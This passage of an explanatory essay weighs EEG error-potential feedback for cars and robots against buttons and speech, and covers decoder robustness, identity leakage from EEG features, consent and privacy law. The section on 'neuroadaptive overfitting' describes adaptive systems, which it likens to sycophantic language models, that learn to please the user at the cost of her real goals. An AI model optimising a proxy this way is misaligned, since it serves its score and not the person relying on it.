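*EdgeWizard* (2026) describes a dry headset that processes EEG on the device. Its signal correlated with that of a neighbouring wet electrode at 0.81 during slow walking, 0.55 during jogging and 0.31 during jumping, and the correlation recovered to 0.85 afterwards. Because the wet electrode moves too, a high correlation may partly reflect noise that both pick up. *A Dry-Contact Ear-EEG System With Continuous Electrode-Skin Impedance Mismatch Monitoring* (2026) describes a prototype that continuously checks the contact between the skin and electrodes worn in the ear. A car could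 use such a check to detect when it had no usable answer from its user's brain signals.

Poor electrode contact can make a decoder much less accurate. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) trained EEGNet to distinguish four imagined movements, and it was correct 59 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A mild simulated loss of electrodes reduced accuracy to 44 percent, and strong added noise reduced it to 29 percent. Bindra did not test error potentials, which might be affected more or less than imagined movements.

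### Why not press a button?

The strongest objection to all this equipment is that a driver can reject the arrow by pressing a button or saying "no, go right".

| | Error potential | Button | Spoken word |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the answer arrive? | Usually 0.6 to 0.8 seconds after the machine's choice | About half a second after it, in the online maze test | After the person has reacted and finished the word |
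| What can go wrong? | The decoder often misreads the reaction | The person may not press in time | The software may mishear |
| What can it convey? | Yes or no | One choice per button | What to do instead |
| What does the user have to prepare? | Fit a headset, and usually calibrate it | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Can she keep her opinion to herself? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The brain signal is not clearly faster than other simple signals, because the decoder has to wait for the response to unfold. It is also less reliable. The kitchen-robot system recognised jaw clenches with 96 percent accuracy, which is odds of 24 to 1. If an error potential is 75 percent reliable, the odds are only 3 to 1, and it takes three independent readings that agree (27 to 1) to provide about as much evidence as one jaw clench.

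Words can also convey far more information. Naming one of ten equally likely cups gives the robot 3.3 bits, while a perfectly decoded error potential gives it at most one. Watching a machine closely enough to produce a clear brain response takes some effort, as does pressing a button.

### Who might still need it?

The best case for using error potentials is to help people who can't move or speak. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* points out that other ways to correct a misread brain command have serious drawbacks. A second device, such as a switch, requires abilities that many users lack. Reserving one imagined movement for "undo" uses up one of the few that a decoder can recognise, and the decoder may misread the "undo" too.

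Spüler and colleagues reported in 2012 that error potentials improved a P300 interface for healthy people and for people with severe motor impairments. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a comparison of error potentials and flickering targets for correcting a wheelchair's route. Users completed more of the task with error potentials, and with lower engagement. But the group with no better option is small, because many people with severe paralysis can still move their eyes or operate a switch. Some people who need this feedback may also produce weaker error potentials, as people with spinal cord injuries did in the robot-arm study.

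The evidence is weaker for people whose hands are busy. The studies with the blasting robot and the ball show that people still produce error potentials while using both hands, but not that these signals work better than a pedal or a spoken word. Even the drivers on the runway could press two buttons on the steering wheel with their thumbs while driving.

A machine might also need feedback more often than people can give it deliberately. This would matter mainly in training, since a car that proposes ten turns on a trip needs only ten answers. When moves in the maze test came every half second, online workers failed to mark most of the wrong ones, but the brain's responses to successive moves also overlap at that pace. With 1.5 seconds between moves, people can still use keys, and in the small comparison from 2023, learning was similar with key presses and brain signals. EEG could spare people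 the monotony of pressing a key thousands of times, but they would still have to watch every move.

### Reactions nobody chose to give

Unlike a button press, an error potential occurs before the person has had time to make a decision. The driver who was surprised by a detour around a closed road, for example, approved of it once she saw the sign. Her first reaction does no harm if the car only pauses and checks again, but if the car also learns to avoid such detours, it will behave in a way she would reject on reflection.

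The user may also be reacting to their own mistake rather than the robot's. *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* notes that when a person and a robot handle an object together, existing methods don't show which of them made the inappropriate move. Suppose a worker tilts a panel the wrong way and notices her mistake while the robot is lifting correctly. A robot that learns from her error potential would become less likely to lift that way again.

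People also have reasons to keep a disagreement to themselves. A worker may not want her employer to know what she thinks of a new robot, and a passenger may accept a small detour to avoid an argument. They can choose not to press a button, but they can't easily suppress a brain response that begins within a quarter of a second. They could look away from the machine, but the machine might then treat the missing response as agreement.

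### Learning not to surprise people

A more gradual risk is the one that Nagarajan sees in AI assistants that keep adapting to signs of success, and calls "neuroadaptive overfitting". In symbols, a change in the assistance makes

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

where P is the short-term measure and G is a goal that the user or a clinician set beforehand. The definition requires the system to change over repeated use. If an arm always helps too much, it is badly designed, but it isn't overfitting in this sense. Nagarajan compares the problem to sycophancy in language models, which can learn from human feedback to please people at the expense of the truth.

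Error potentials would make a tempting short-term measure. Suppose a car can take the driver's usual route or an unfamiliar one that is five minutes faster and that she would prefer if she knew about it. The unfamiliar turn surprises her half the time. Take a decoder that detects 73.5 percent of error potentials and raises a false alarm after 8 percent of other reactions. It will report an error after

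0.5 × 73.5% + 0.5 × 8% ≈ 41%

of the unfamiliar turns, but after only 8 percent of the usual ones. A car that learns to minimise these reports will settle on the slower route. Its score improves, and she loses five minutes a day. She would probably get used to the faster route after a few trips, but by then the car has stopped proposing it.

People often like predictable machines, which makes this drift harder to notice. In one study that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, people moved a robot arm that used different strategies to avoid positions it could not handle. They preferred the more predictable strategy, which also evoked weaker error signals. Avoiding surprising the user can therefore improve a robot at first and only later conflict with the user's aims.

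Nagarajan's paper offers an argument but no data, and does not show that any existing BMI has drifted in this way. Engineers could adapt its proposed tests to the car by measuring travel times, counting how often the driver overrides the car, and asking her now and then whether she is satisfied. If detected errors fell while these measures got worse, the car would be learning to avoid her reactions instead of serving her. Engineers could also let an error potential stop a single action but require a deliberate answer from the driver before the car changed its habits.

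### What else a recording reveals

Bindra's audit does contain data, though from imagined movements and emotions instead of error potentials. To test whether a decoder reveals more than it should, Bindra trained a network to recognise emotions in the EEG of 15 people, then tried to identify the people from the network's internal features. On recordings from a later session, the best method identified the right person 48.1 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing. When Bindra shuffled the names in the training data, the result fell to chance, which suggests that the features contained information about identity. Removing the 12 directions in the data that best distinguished people reduced correct identifications to about 30 percent.

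Picking one person out of 15 is much easier than picking one out of a million. But the result means a company can't assume that discarding the raw EEG and keeping only the decoder's features makes its data anonymous. Storing only the final yes or no would be safer, though a long list of accepted and rejected routes also reveals a lot about a driver.

The audit also covered safety certificates. A common type guarantees that if a disturbance in the EEG is no larger than ε, the decoder's output will change by at most Lε, where L is a number calculated from the network. L can be huge, so the guarantee can still allow a change large enough to turn "no error" into "error". The label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the best label's score exceeds the second-best by more than about √2 Lε. In Bindra's tests, no recording met this condition for any disturbance above zero. Disturbances of size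 0.25 designed to mislead EEGNet cut its accuracy from 59 to 34 percent, while the certificate remained valid for all nine people. Accidental noise rarely resembles these designed disturbances, but a buyer should ask how often the decoder is right under realistic noise, not only whether it has a certificate.

### Consent and the law

A driver who agrees to wear a headset hasn't agreed to each thing it records, because she doesn't choose which reactions to share once the system is running. Consent is also less free when refusing has consequences, as it may for a worker whose employer introduces an EEG-based emergency stop. At a minimum, users would need to know which reactions the system reads, what it changes in response, who can see the recordings and how to switch it off while still using the machine.

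Lawmakers have begun to cover such data. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is not legally binding. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own provisions in 2025. Colorado requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, but its 2024 amendment covers neural data only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. The amendment might not cover a carmaker that used EEG only to check whether the driver agreed with a turn, even though Bindra's results suggest that someone could identify drivers from the same data. California's law has no such condition, but it mainly lets consumers limit how a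 business uses the data beyond providing the service. It also excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so a car that inferred disagreement from a camera image of the driver's frown would not be collecting neural data.

### Who is responsible for a misread veto?

These are privacy laws, and they don't settle who is to blame if a car misreads its driver. Suppose the car cancels a correct turn because the decoder detected an error potential, and the new route leads to a collision. The driver did not press or say anything. The car's log shows that she "disagreed", but that is only the decoder's label, and she may be unable to prove that she didn't object. Nagarajan raises a similar problem with robot arms, where responsibility becomes unclear if the AI did most of the steering.

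If the car is rarely wrong, most detected errors are false alarms, so it is unfair to presume that the driver wanted the change.

A manufacturer could reduce the problem by having the machine ask the user when the decoder detects an error signal, then follow the answer the user gives by button or voice. The log should record the machine's proposal, the decoder's estimated probability and the driver's deliberate answer separately. When there is no time to ask, a brain signal could safely count toward a decision to stop a slow-moving robot arm, but it should not be able to cancel a car's emergency braking.
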